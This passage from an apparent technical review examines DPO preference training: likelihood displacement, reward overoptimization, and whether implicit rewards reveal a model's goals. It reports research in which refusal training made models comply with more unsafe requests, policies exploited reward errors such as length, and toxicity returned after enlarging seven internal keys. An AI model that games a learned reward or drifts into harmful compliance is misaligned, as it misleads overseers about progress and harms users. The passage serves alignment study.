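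Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to producing high ranking accuracy, but leaving a ranking uncorrected is often the right result for this objective. A margin of 4.7 implies that 99% of annotators prefer the chosen response. If the real share is 70%, a policy that reached that margin to reverse the ranking would have learned a badly exaggerated reward. The pairs hardest to learn were also much longer than the easy ones, as expected if differences in log-probability accumulate over many tokens.

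Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with the quality of responses the model generated. They had GPT-4 judge Pythia 2.8B's answers to 500 training prompts at several points during DPO. Early on, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the model's parameters had moved far enough from their starting point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Test loss was still falling, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline in win rate.

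Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the model with the reference log-ratio in the loss multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2. Larger factors kept ranking accuracy and win rate more closely aligned. They suspect that increasing margins too much damages general writing ability, most of which comes from pretraining.

### The claim of a hidden assumption

Yang and colleagues think that pairs like the one with 70% agreement violate an unstated assumption in DPO's derivation. They agree that the algebra still holds for such pairs, but argue that DPO and RLHF then have different optima.

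The proof starts at the RLHF optimum, makes the chosen response of one such pair slightly more probable relative to the rejected one, and shows that the DPO loss falls. The loss falls only if every label for the pair favours the same response. If 30% of the labels favour the other response, as Bradley-Terry implies for a 70% preference, widening the margin beyond the optimal one raises the loss. If all the labels agree, DPO has no finite optimum for any pair, whichever response the reference model favours.

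Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that improve on the reference model's ranking of a pair but still favour the rejected response. Whenever their condition fails, even slightly, the RLHF optimum lies in that space. They acknowledge that RLHF would also favour the rejected response, but consider this acceptable because RLHF explicitly trades reward against divergence from the reference model. DPO, however, is meant to make the same trade-off.

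Their measurements are more useful than the theorem. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model and a beta of 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback violated the condition. The average reward gap was only 0.02, which would mean that annotators preferred the chosen response 50.5% of the time. Real preferences are probably clearer, but even a gap of one point would shift the log-ratio by only 10, which is small next to its standard deviation of 47. If the log-ratios are roughly normal and centred on zero, about 42% of pairs would still violate the condition. Low ranking accuracy is therefore a normal result of this objective at common settings.

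Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires a wider margin for each pair. To test it, they first spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs with correct labels. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
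|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO clearly works better with a bad starting model. Its advantage was much smaller with the normal reference model, at 26.6% against 25.1%, though a different version of GPT-4 judged those answers. It is also unclear whether correcting the rankings causes the improvement. A simpler method removed the supposed flaw directly by replacing every negative reference log-ratio with zero, but it reached only 23.9% in a comparison where CPO reached 34.0%.

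### Why chosen responses lose probability

Ranking accuracy compares two responses with each other. Both can become less probable at once, and then some third response must gain.

Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q* that we should expect DPO to lower the probability of chosen responses. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so these responses resemble samples from the reference model. The equation that penalises reference-like padding also gives such samples a negative average reward whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In an experiment with Reddit summaries, the chosen responses' rewards fell when fine-tuning came first. Without that step, they stayed above zero and showed little trend.

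The argument explains why a fall is unsurprising, but it applies to an average over everything the reference model might write. A policy could memorize the chosen responses in its training data and make them more probable while this average fell. The argument also leaves open which responses become more probable.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall "likelihood displacement". They studied its cause in a very simple case of DPO. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was a single token. They first fine-tuned on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one preference pair. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

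| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
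| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

A large fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the token "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

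Displacement also occurred in models that skipped the initial fine-tuning, so that step cannot be the whole explanation. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the effect when trained on a single example, so limited capacity and conflicts between training examples, the causes given in earlier work, cannot fully explain it either.

### Where the probability goes

The analysis by Razin and colleagues uses the output matrix $U$ introduced earlier, which has one row for each token. Training on one pair of single-token responses changes the log-probability of any other token $z$ at a rate proportional to

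$$\langle U_z,\; U_{y_w} - U_{y_l}\rangle + c(t)$$

where $c(t)$ is the same for all these other tokens. The tokens that gain most are those whose rows align with the difference between the chosen and rejected rows. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, subtraction removes much of what they have in common, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

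A one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No" over "Never". Suppose each token's row is a single number that measures agreement, and training changes only the hidden representation. The difference between the rows for "No" and "Never" is −2 − (−3) = +1, so training pushes the representation towards agreement. A step of 0.5 has this effect:

| Token | Row | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
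|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 0.80 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Never | −3 | 0.10 | −1.5 | 0.04 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.10 | +1.0 | 0.46 |

The step lowers the loss, because "No" goes from 8 times as probable as "Never" to about 13 times. But "Yes" gains far more than either. A real model has thousands of dimensions and also updates the rows, which helps the chosen token, so the effect is usually weaker.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) had offered another explanation for displacement, which they called the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of a response raises the raw scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely. Razin and colleagues prove that this cannot cause displacement in the setting that Ren and Sutherland studied, where the hidden representation is fixed and responses have one token. Raising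 the chosen token's probability lowers the other tokens' scores by the same amounts, so the two effects cancel. The chosen token's score then rises, the rejected token's score falls, and the other scores stay the same, so the chosen token must become more probable.

The cancellation depends on both tokens following the same text. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected texts soon diverge, so the two pushes act at different positions. Squeezing could therefore still contribute there. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why chosen responses lose probability late in DPO training.

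By then the rejected responses are already very unlikely, which makes squeezing stronger. In the experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the model's confidence in most responses fell much faster during DPO than during ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that process images and text. It attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. Their loss is small, but the DPO weight often does not shrink enough to make their gradient negligible. For this reason, *MaPPO* (2025) proposes reducing how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected responses.

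The two mechanisms can work together. In a small training step, a token's probability increases by its current probability times the change in its log-probability. Tokens that are already likely and well aligned with the training direction therefore gain the most.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. It adds up the hidden representations at every position of each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum:

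$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_{x,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_{x,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses' log-probability always fell further on sets with higher scores, and it rose on the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how far the log-probability fell. The raw score partly reflects length, because a longer rejected response adds more inner products and almost all of them are positive.

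### Refusal training that produced compliance

Displacement becomes a safety problem when probability shifts to harmful responses. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. Each model generated two responses to every request. A judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers, and a reward model ranked the pairs in which both responses refused or both complied.

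Before DPO, both models refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the preference pairs. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates fell by similar amounts on new requests. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain these drops.

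The policies were still following their implicit rewards, which had become positive for the compliant answers that gained probability. The preference pairs compared those answers with refusals too rarely. On a set where most pairs contain two refusals, reward accuracy would mainly measure whether the reward ranks the better refusal higher, and it could improve while the model became less safe.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented the fall, but increased refusals less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many chat models, and they do not claim that displacement is usually harmful. Displacement is more dangerous in tasks such as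 mathematics, where few responses are correct and almost all the displaced probability goes to wrong ones.

### Searching for more probable answers

If a DPO policy has learned a good reward, searching more thoroughly for responses to which it assigns high probability should improve its answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of sampling one token at a time. With a DPO policy, beam search looks for responses that score highly on a combination of implicit reward and reference log-probability. It doesn't need the separate value model that other systems train to guide such a search.

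Pythia 2.8B policies trained with three values of beta summarized 256 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with the ones people had preferred. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as overoptimization, meaning that the search finds responses that score well because of errors in the reward. The growth in length needs further explanation, because a sum of log-probabilities normally favours short text. Beam-search software commonly divides the sum by length, which removes this preference and could lead the search to select long, repetitive text. The experiment shows that moderate search helps and wide search hurts, but not how much of the harm comes from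 errors in the learned reward and how much from side effects of the search.

### Overoptimization during DPO training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization systematically for explicit reward models. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a second, less accurate one on labels from the first. Optimizing too hard against the second model lowered the score given by the first, in a pattern that changed smoothly with the second model's size.

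Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is prone to reward overoptimization, even though it never optimizes a separate reward model or scores new responses during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC (a hinge loss). They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

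As the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate first rose and then fell. With a low beta, which allows more movement, most policies did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models moved furthest, and their win rates began to fall almost at once. IPO was the most resistant to this decline, and its largest model showed little or none. Rafailov and colleagues report similar trends for Gemma 2 2B and for HH-RLHF.

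They describe the curve with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the win rate follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the results establish that there is a peak more firmly than they establish this formula.

The policy's own responses have an average implicit reward of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is $\beta d^2$. For a fixed beta, moving right along the curve therefore increases this average. Beyond the peak, the average keeps rising while GPT-4 rates the responses lower. A developer who monitored only the average would see what looked like steady progress, because any movement away from the reference model raises it, whether or not the responses improve.

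Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against how far the probability of chosen responses fell on held-out data. As the fall grew larger, win rates again improved at first and then declined. The best models had lost some probability on chosen responses, so preventing that loss entirely might also prevent useful learning.

Held-out reward accuracy was no better for deciding when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss did not predict the win rate well either, so choosing a checkpoint requires generating responses and judging them.

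Part of the error that grows with training is a preference for longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a policy's responses predicted their implicit rewards, and found that it did so best for the smallest model and for policies that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference model. Penalizing length during training changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse, so models trained with DPO must learn to exaggerate other features too.

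## What the implicit reward can say about a model's goal

When a DPO policy's answers keep getting longer, people readily say that the model wants length. The implicit reward seems like a way to check such claims, because it scores every response and the policy is optimal for those scores under the KL penalty.

There are good reasons to read the implicit reward as a model's goal. Researchers usually have to infer a person's or an animal's goal from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this by searching for a reward that would explain the observed choices, but the result depends on how skilled the chooser is assumed to be. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property in a network's internal state, may find information that the network never uses. The implicit reward avoids both problems. Once the reference model and beta are fixed, an exact formula gives the reward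 of any response, including responses the model would almost never write. DPO also fitted this reward to people's preferences. If all of a chess player's moves were optimal for one way of scoring positions, most observers would take that scoring to be what the player was aiming for.

### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

The chess player's optimality would be informative only if someone had written down the scoring before watching the games. With the implicit reward, the analyst derives the scoring from the policy, which guarantees that the policy is optimal for it. Take any policy $\pi$, any positive $\beta$ and any reference model that gives some probability to every response $\pi$ can write. Putting the implicit reward into the formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives

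$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi(y \mid x)$$

These probabilities sum to 1, so $Z(x) = 1$ and the optimum is $\pi$ itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves this as a lemma, which holds regardless of how $\pi$ was produced.

The same algebra shows what the supposed goal amounts to. If some other policy $\pi'$ tries to maximize $\pi$'s implicit reward under the KL penalty, its result on a prompt is

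$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

The reference model has dropped out, leaving only a penalty for differing from $\pi$. The task $\pi$ performs perfectly is therefore behaving like $\pi$.

A second part of the lemma is more favourable to the goal reading. If the model's goal were some other reward and $\pi$ were the KL-regularized optimum for it, the formula would recover that goal, up to the usual constant for each prompt. But the formula also gives a well-formed reward if the model has no such goal. The policy is optimal in both cases, so its optimality cannot show whether the model has such a goal.

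High accuracy on held-out preference pairs is better evidence, because an arbitrary log-ratio would score about 50%. But it shows only that the implicit reward correlates with something people care about. Even the log-ratio of a model fine-tuned without preference training to its base model beat chance on RewardBench.

### The same policy with different reference models

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a beta of 1, its implicit reward depends on the reference model as follows:

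| Reference probabilities | Reward of answer 1 | Reward of answer 2 | Reward of answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.29 | 1.10 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.59 | −0.11 | −1.20 |

Answer 1 scores highest against the first reference model and lowest against the second, although the policy is the same in every row. In the first case, training doubled the probability of answer 1. In the second, it made answer 1 slightly less likely and tripled the probability of answer 2. The reward measures only how the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, so answer 3, whose probability did not change in either case, scores zero in both rows.

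Such omissions could mislead someone looking for a model's goal. A model might flatter users as much after DPO as it did before. If training left the probabilities of flattering and plain replies unchanged, all these replies would have a reward of zero, and the model would appear indifferent to flattery. Using a uniform reference model, as in the last row, avoids the omission because the reward then ranks the answers by the policy's own probabilities. For real text, however, nearly every possible string of tokens is gibberish, so a reward computed this way would mostly reflect spelling and grammar.

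DPO has a natural reference model, the one from which training started. The log-ratio to that model is a good record of what DPO changed, but treating it as the model's goal leads to odd results. For example, when a new round of iterative DPO makes the current policy the reference, the implicit reward of every response becomes zero, even though the model's weights and behaviour are unchanged.

### Values inherited from pretraining

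In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give a real example of preferences that a model has before any preference training. They studied ten explicit reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models. They used 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer, then compared the scores for words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") with those for words about communion (such as "love" and "friends").

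When prompted for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the models were prompted for something bad. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the token probabilities of the chat models and of the pretrained models they were built from.

They then treated the difference between two chat models as an implicit reward. With Gemma 2 2B as the reference model and Llama 3.2 3B as the policy, "Freedom" scored highest. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a piece of Markdown formatting. They repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all of them.

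Llama wasn't fine-tuned from Gemma, so the implicit reward computed for Llama with Gemma as the reference model doesn't correspond to any training that took place. It still usefully describes how the two models differ. But treating it as Llama's goal would be arbitrary, because a different reference model would imply a different goal.

Christian and colleagues also had to change the formula to make it useful. The raw log-ratio can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, while a word that goes from 10% to 60% gets only 1.8. They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

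$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi_1(a \mid x) + \pi_2(a \mid x)\big)\,\log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid x)}{\pi_1(a \mid x)}$$

The weighted score is 0.63 for the word and almost zero for the junk token. In a test on a Gemma model fine-tuned to favour ten words about authority, it recovered those words better than the alternatives tried. The weighting makes the reward readable, but the second model is no longer the KL-regularized optimum for the weighted score, and that exact relationship was what made the reward attractive as a description of the model's goal.

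The inherited values also persisted through preference training. Christian and colleagues trained explicit reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data and tracked their rankings. The gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and Qwen still differed from the other two families after that.

An implicit reward could fail to show such values. A DPO policy built on Llama and its reference model would both start with Llama's leaning towards "Freedom". Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's cancels any part of the leaning that DPO didn't change, so the implicit reward could look neutral between "Freedom" and "Love" while the policy kept answering "Freedom". An explicit reward model built on Llama would show the leaning in its scores. Christian and colleagues did not train DPO models,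 so this is a prediction from the formula, but it would be simple to check.

### What preferences and behaviour leave undetermined

Several rewards might fit even unlimited data about a model or its annotators. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much uncertainty about the reward remains with each kind of data, for an agent that moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step.

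| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Potential-based shaping with one starting value, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete sequences | All of the above and the scale of the reward, possibly more |
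| A policy that favours better actions in proportion to an exponential of their value | Potential-based shaping, and how a step's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| A policy that takes only the best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

Noise in the judgements helps because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of judgements favouring one response depends on the size of the gap in reward. An annotator who never errs chooses the better response every time, whatever the gap, so their choices show only which response has the higher reward. This advantage depends on knowing the exact noise model and having many judgements of every pair, which preference datasets rarely provide.

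The constant that DPO leaves undetermined for each prompt doesn't affect training, but it matters for claims about a model's goal. A model whose goal placed far more value on answering medical questions than on writing poems could have the same implicit reward as one whose goal placed equal value on both, provided the two models had the same preferences between responses to each prompt.

Behaviour leaves another question open. The policies that Skalse and colleagues analyse have no reference model. One can add a reference model to their framework by treating its log-probability as part of the reward, which makes the total for a whole response

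$$\hat r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Observing the policy can determine only the combined contribution of the implicit reward and the reference model, up to an additive constant for each prompt. How much of that total counts as a goal, rather than a tendency from before preference training, depends on the reference model, which the analyst supplies. The scale of the implicit reward is also undetermined, because doubling beta in the formula doubles every implicit reward without changing the policy.

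Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose an assistant can search for a record in database A, which has it 90% of the time, or database B, which has it 10% of the time. One reward gives a point for finding the record. Another gives 0.9 for searching A and 0.1 for searching B, whether or not the record is found. With a beta of 1 and a reference model that chooses each database half the time, both rewards lead to a policy that searches A 69% of the time. If the databases swapped contents, the first reward would lead to a policy that searches A only 31% of the time, while the second would still lead to 69%.

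The implicit reward resembles the second of these rewards. It scores the search command based on the preceding text, so it would still favour A after the swap. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result: a reward learned in one environment can take almost any value at steps that have different outcomes in another. Their result applies when the reward may depend on a step's outcome. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a model only writes text, because each token has a single outcome, which is the existing text with that token added. It becomes relevant once the model uses tools whose results it can't fully predict.

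### What a fixed set of test responses can miss

Most tests of a reward use responses collected in advance, whereas the policy's behaviour consists of responses it writes itself. Lamparth and colleagues study this gap when a developer tries to remove a bias from a reward. In their constructed example, the learned reward is the sum of three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality, but only quality has real value. The developer removes length from the reward and computes the new optimal policy.

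Whether this helps depends on how the features go together in the reference model's responses. With a beta of 1, the four cases in their proof come out as follows, with 0.1 as an example of the small positive correlation in the third:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
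| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The same correction raises quality in two cases and lowers it in the other two. A test on fixed responses can't distinguish them, even if it includes the true quality of every response, because the reward gives those responses the same scores in all four cases.

The result extends to DPO. Four DPO policies with these reference models can have implicit rewards that agree on the margin of every possible pair, so they would get identical results on RewardBench or any similar test. Yet the average quality of their responses before the correction is 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.5. If the implicit reward is taken to be the goal, then all four have the same goal and differ only in their habits. That description is coherent, but the goal would then not be enough to predict what a model writes.

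The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues also give a practical example, in which they used an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a penalty on length. Compared with training without the penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam did not change, so a developer who checked only length and the exam would have considered the penalty a success.

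Sampling from the policies before and after the correction resolves the ambiguity, as long as the developer can measure quality and knows which other features to watch. The developer could also sample from the reference model and weight each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. This avoids new sampling but becomes unreliable when the two models differ much. With a beta of 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward of zero.

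### Whether the network uses the reward

A reward can accurately describe a system's behavior without playing any part in producing it. A falling ball follows a path that minimizes a certain mathematical quantity, but nothing inside the ball computes that quantity. To say that a language model pursues its implicit reward, and is not just described by it, one would want evidence that the network represents something like this reward and that the representation guides its choices.

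Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to a rewarded action. A trained agent may come to seek reward, but it may just as well have acquired other motives or habits that happened to lead to reward during training. The argument applies even more directly to DPO, in which the model never receives a reward and the implicit reward only affects the size of each update.

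To compute its own implicit reward, a policy would also need the reference model's probabilities, but the reference model is no longer available when the policy answers a user. The policy could have access to the reward only if its weights still held a good approximation of the reference model.

### What DPO changes inside a model

That condition is plausible, since DPO left most of the earlier model in place in one small model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and then compared the weights before and after.

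At each layer, GPT-2 adds many stored vectors to its internal state, each weighted by how well the current state matches a corresponding key. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognized toxic comments from the model's internal state with 94% accuracy, then used it to find stored vectors that push the model towards insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the internal state reduced the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305.

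DPO reduced toxicity further, to 0.208, but left every part of the network, including the toxic vectors, almost unchanged. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal state so that it matched the toxic vectors' keys less well, which weakened those vectors' effect. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by enlarging seven of the keys tenfold. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model's general ability to predict text did not decline.

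These findings fit a learned detour around the toxic vectors better than a represented goal. Nothing in them suggests that the model evaluates possible continuations for toxicity and picks the least toxic. They also show that the model still has its toxic vectors, which the implicit reward can't show. A model without those vectors could have the same token probabilities, and hence the same implicit reward, but enlarging seven keys would make only the model that still has them toxic again.

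The study provides limited evidence about goals in general. GPT-2 medium is a small model from 2019, and Lee and colleagues looked for the cause of reduced toxicity, not for a representation of reward. Their training data may also have favoured a simple mechanism, because they generated the toxic responses by steering GPT-2 with the same probe. The preference pairs therefore differed along a direction that already existed in the model's internal state.

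*MetaSteer* (2026), which draws on work by Raina and colleagues, offers a similar picture in mathematical form. For a choice between two single tokens, the quickest way to widen the gap in log-probability is to move the final hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' rows of the output matrix. To a first approximation, DPO then adds a fixed vector $v$ to the hidden state. If this were all that DPO did, and the output matrix $U$ stayed the same, the implicit reward of a single token $a$ would be

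$$\hat r(x,a) = \beta\,\langle U_a, v\rangle + c(x)$$

Apart from the constant, the approximation does not depend on the prompt. If it held generally, each token would have a fixed advantage or disadvantage in every context, which is closer to a change of vocabulary than to a goal. However, the approximation is local to a particular pair of tokens, and real DPO models do respond to context. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the shift was also fairly uniform, but it occurred before the last layers, which could turn the same shift into different effects on different prompts.

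### Whether a predictive reward is all a goal need be

Some philosophers would deny that a system needs an internal representation of a goal to have one. Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. People attribute goals to a mouse without inspecting its brain. If a reward with a short description predicted what a language model does in new situations, then for Dennett the model would have that reward as its goal in the only sense that matters, whatever its weights looked like.

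MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. For a given utility function $\mathcal{U}$, they consider agents at every level of competence, from random to perfect, that are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. They then measure how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the real system's decisions than random guessing does:

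$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_{\mathcal{U}}}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\log \pi_{\mathcal{U}}(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, each of which has $n_D$ options, and the predictions may depend on what the system observes. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of a cheese-seeker predicts the cheese's direction with probability 80%, and its predictions have an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing uniformly gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

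This approach can also show that a system has a narrower goal than its designers intended. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching any of several squares. As they added more of these squares, the agent's score for the intended goal fell. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted its moves, the score stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares.

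MacDermott and colleagues warn that the measure reveals little about a language model if the utility function concerns the text the model writes. With a flexible enough utility function over its own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. The implicit reward is such a function, and it predicts the policy's behaviour only by containing a complete copy of the policy, so Dennett's standard gives it no special support. Computing the implicit reward for a model with 8 billion parameters takes two models of that size, and the reward is no simpler than the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

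MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goals in terms of things other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For a language model, these could be whether a program passes its tests or whether a user changes their mind. They also mention the option of penalizing complicated utility functions instead.

The second option suggests a better use for the implicit reward, as the thing to be explained. Take a simple candidate reward $u$, such as a point for each refusal of a dangerous request, and let $\pi_u$ be the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{wu}$, with the best-fitting weight $w$. The share of DPO's effect that $u$ accounts for is

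$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u)}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The implicit reward always accounts for 100% of the change, by the self-optimality result. A simpler candidate reward may account for less. In the first row of the three-answer table, a reward that gives answer 1 one point and the others zero accounts for 92%. If a few readable features accounted for most of the change on prompts not used to fit them, that would be a substantial finding about what DPO taught the model, though it would not cover what the model already did before DPO.

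### Tests that would separate the views

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "goal" means, and no experiment will settle that. The rest concerns how a DPO model behaves when conditions change and how it works inside, which researchers can test:

1. Fit a simple reward to the model's behaviour on some prompts, then predict its behaviour on other subjects and with other wording. A goal should carry over to a paraphrase. The failures of implicit rewards on reworded responses suggest that much of what DPO teaches is tied to particular words, at least in small models.
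2. Change which actions lead to which results, as in the example with two databases, and tell the model about the change. A model that pursues the result should switch to the action that now produces it. A model with a trained habit should keep using the old one.
3. Block the usual route to the result and see whether the model finds another. The log-ratio contains no prediction that it will, unless the new route also gained probability in training.
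4. Look for an internal signal that predicts the reward of a response before the model has written it, then alter the signal. If the network uses it as a goal, the model's choices should change in a consistent way across unrelated tasks. Altering one of many separate habits should affect only the situations in which that habit applies.
5. Compute the log-ratio against several earlier checkpoints, including the pretrained model. A preference that appears only with one reference model reflects a particular stage of training. One that is visible in the policy's behaviour but absent from all the later ratios probably dates from pretraining.

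The first three tests need only the model's behaviour, so someone who shares Dennett's view could accept them as decisive. MacDermott and colleagues note that in any such test, a false goal can predict behaviour well if it correlates with the true one. Studying the network's internals could reveal the difference in advance, but they consider behavioural tests more practical for now. The two kinds of evidence could also conflict if a model passed every behavioural test but its internals turned out to be a large collection of separate habits. Dennett's followers would say that it had the goal anyway, while those who require a representation would say that it only acted as if it did and would expect it to fail in some situation nobody had tried.
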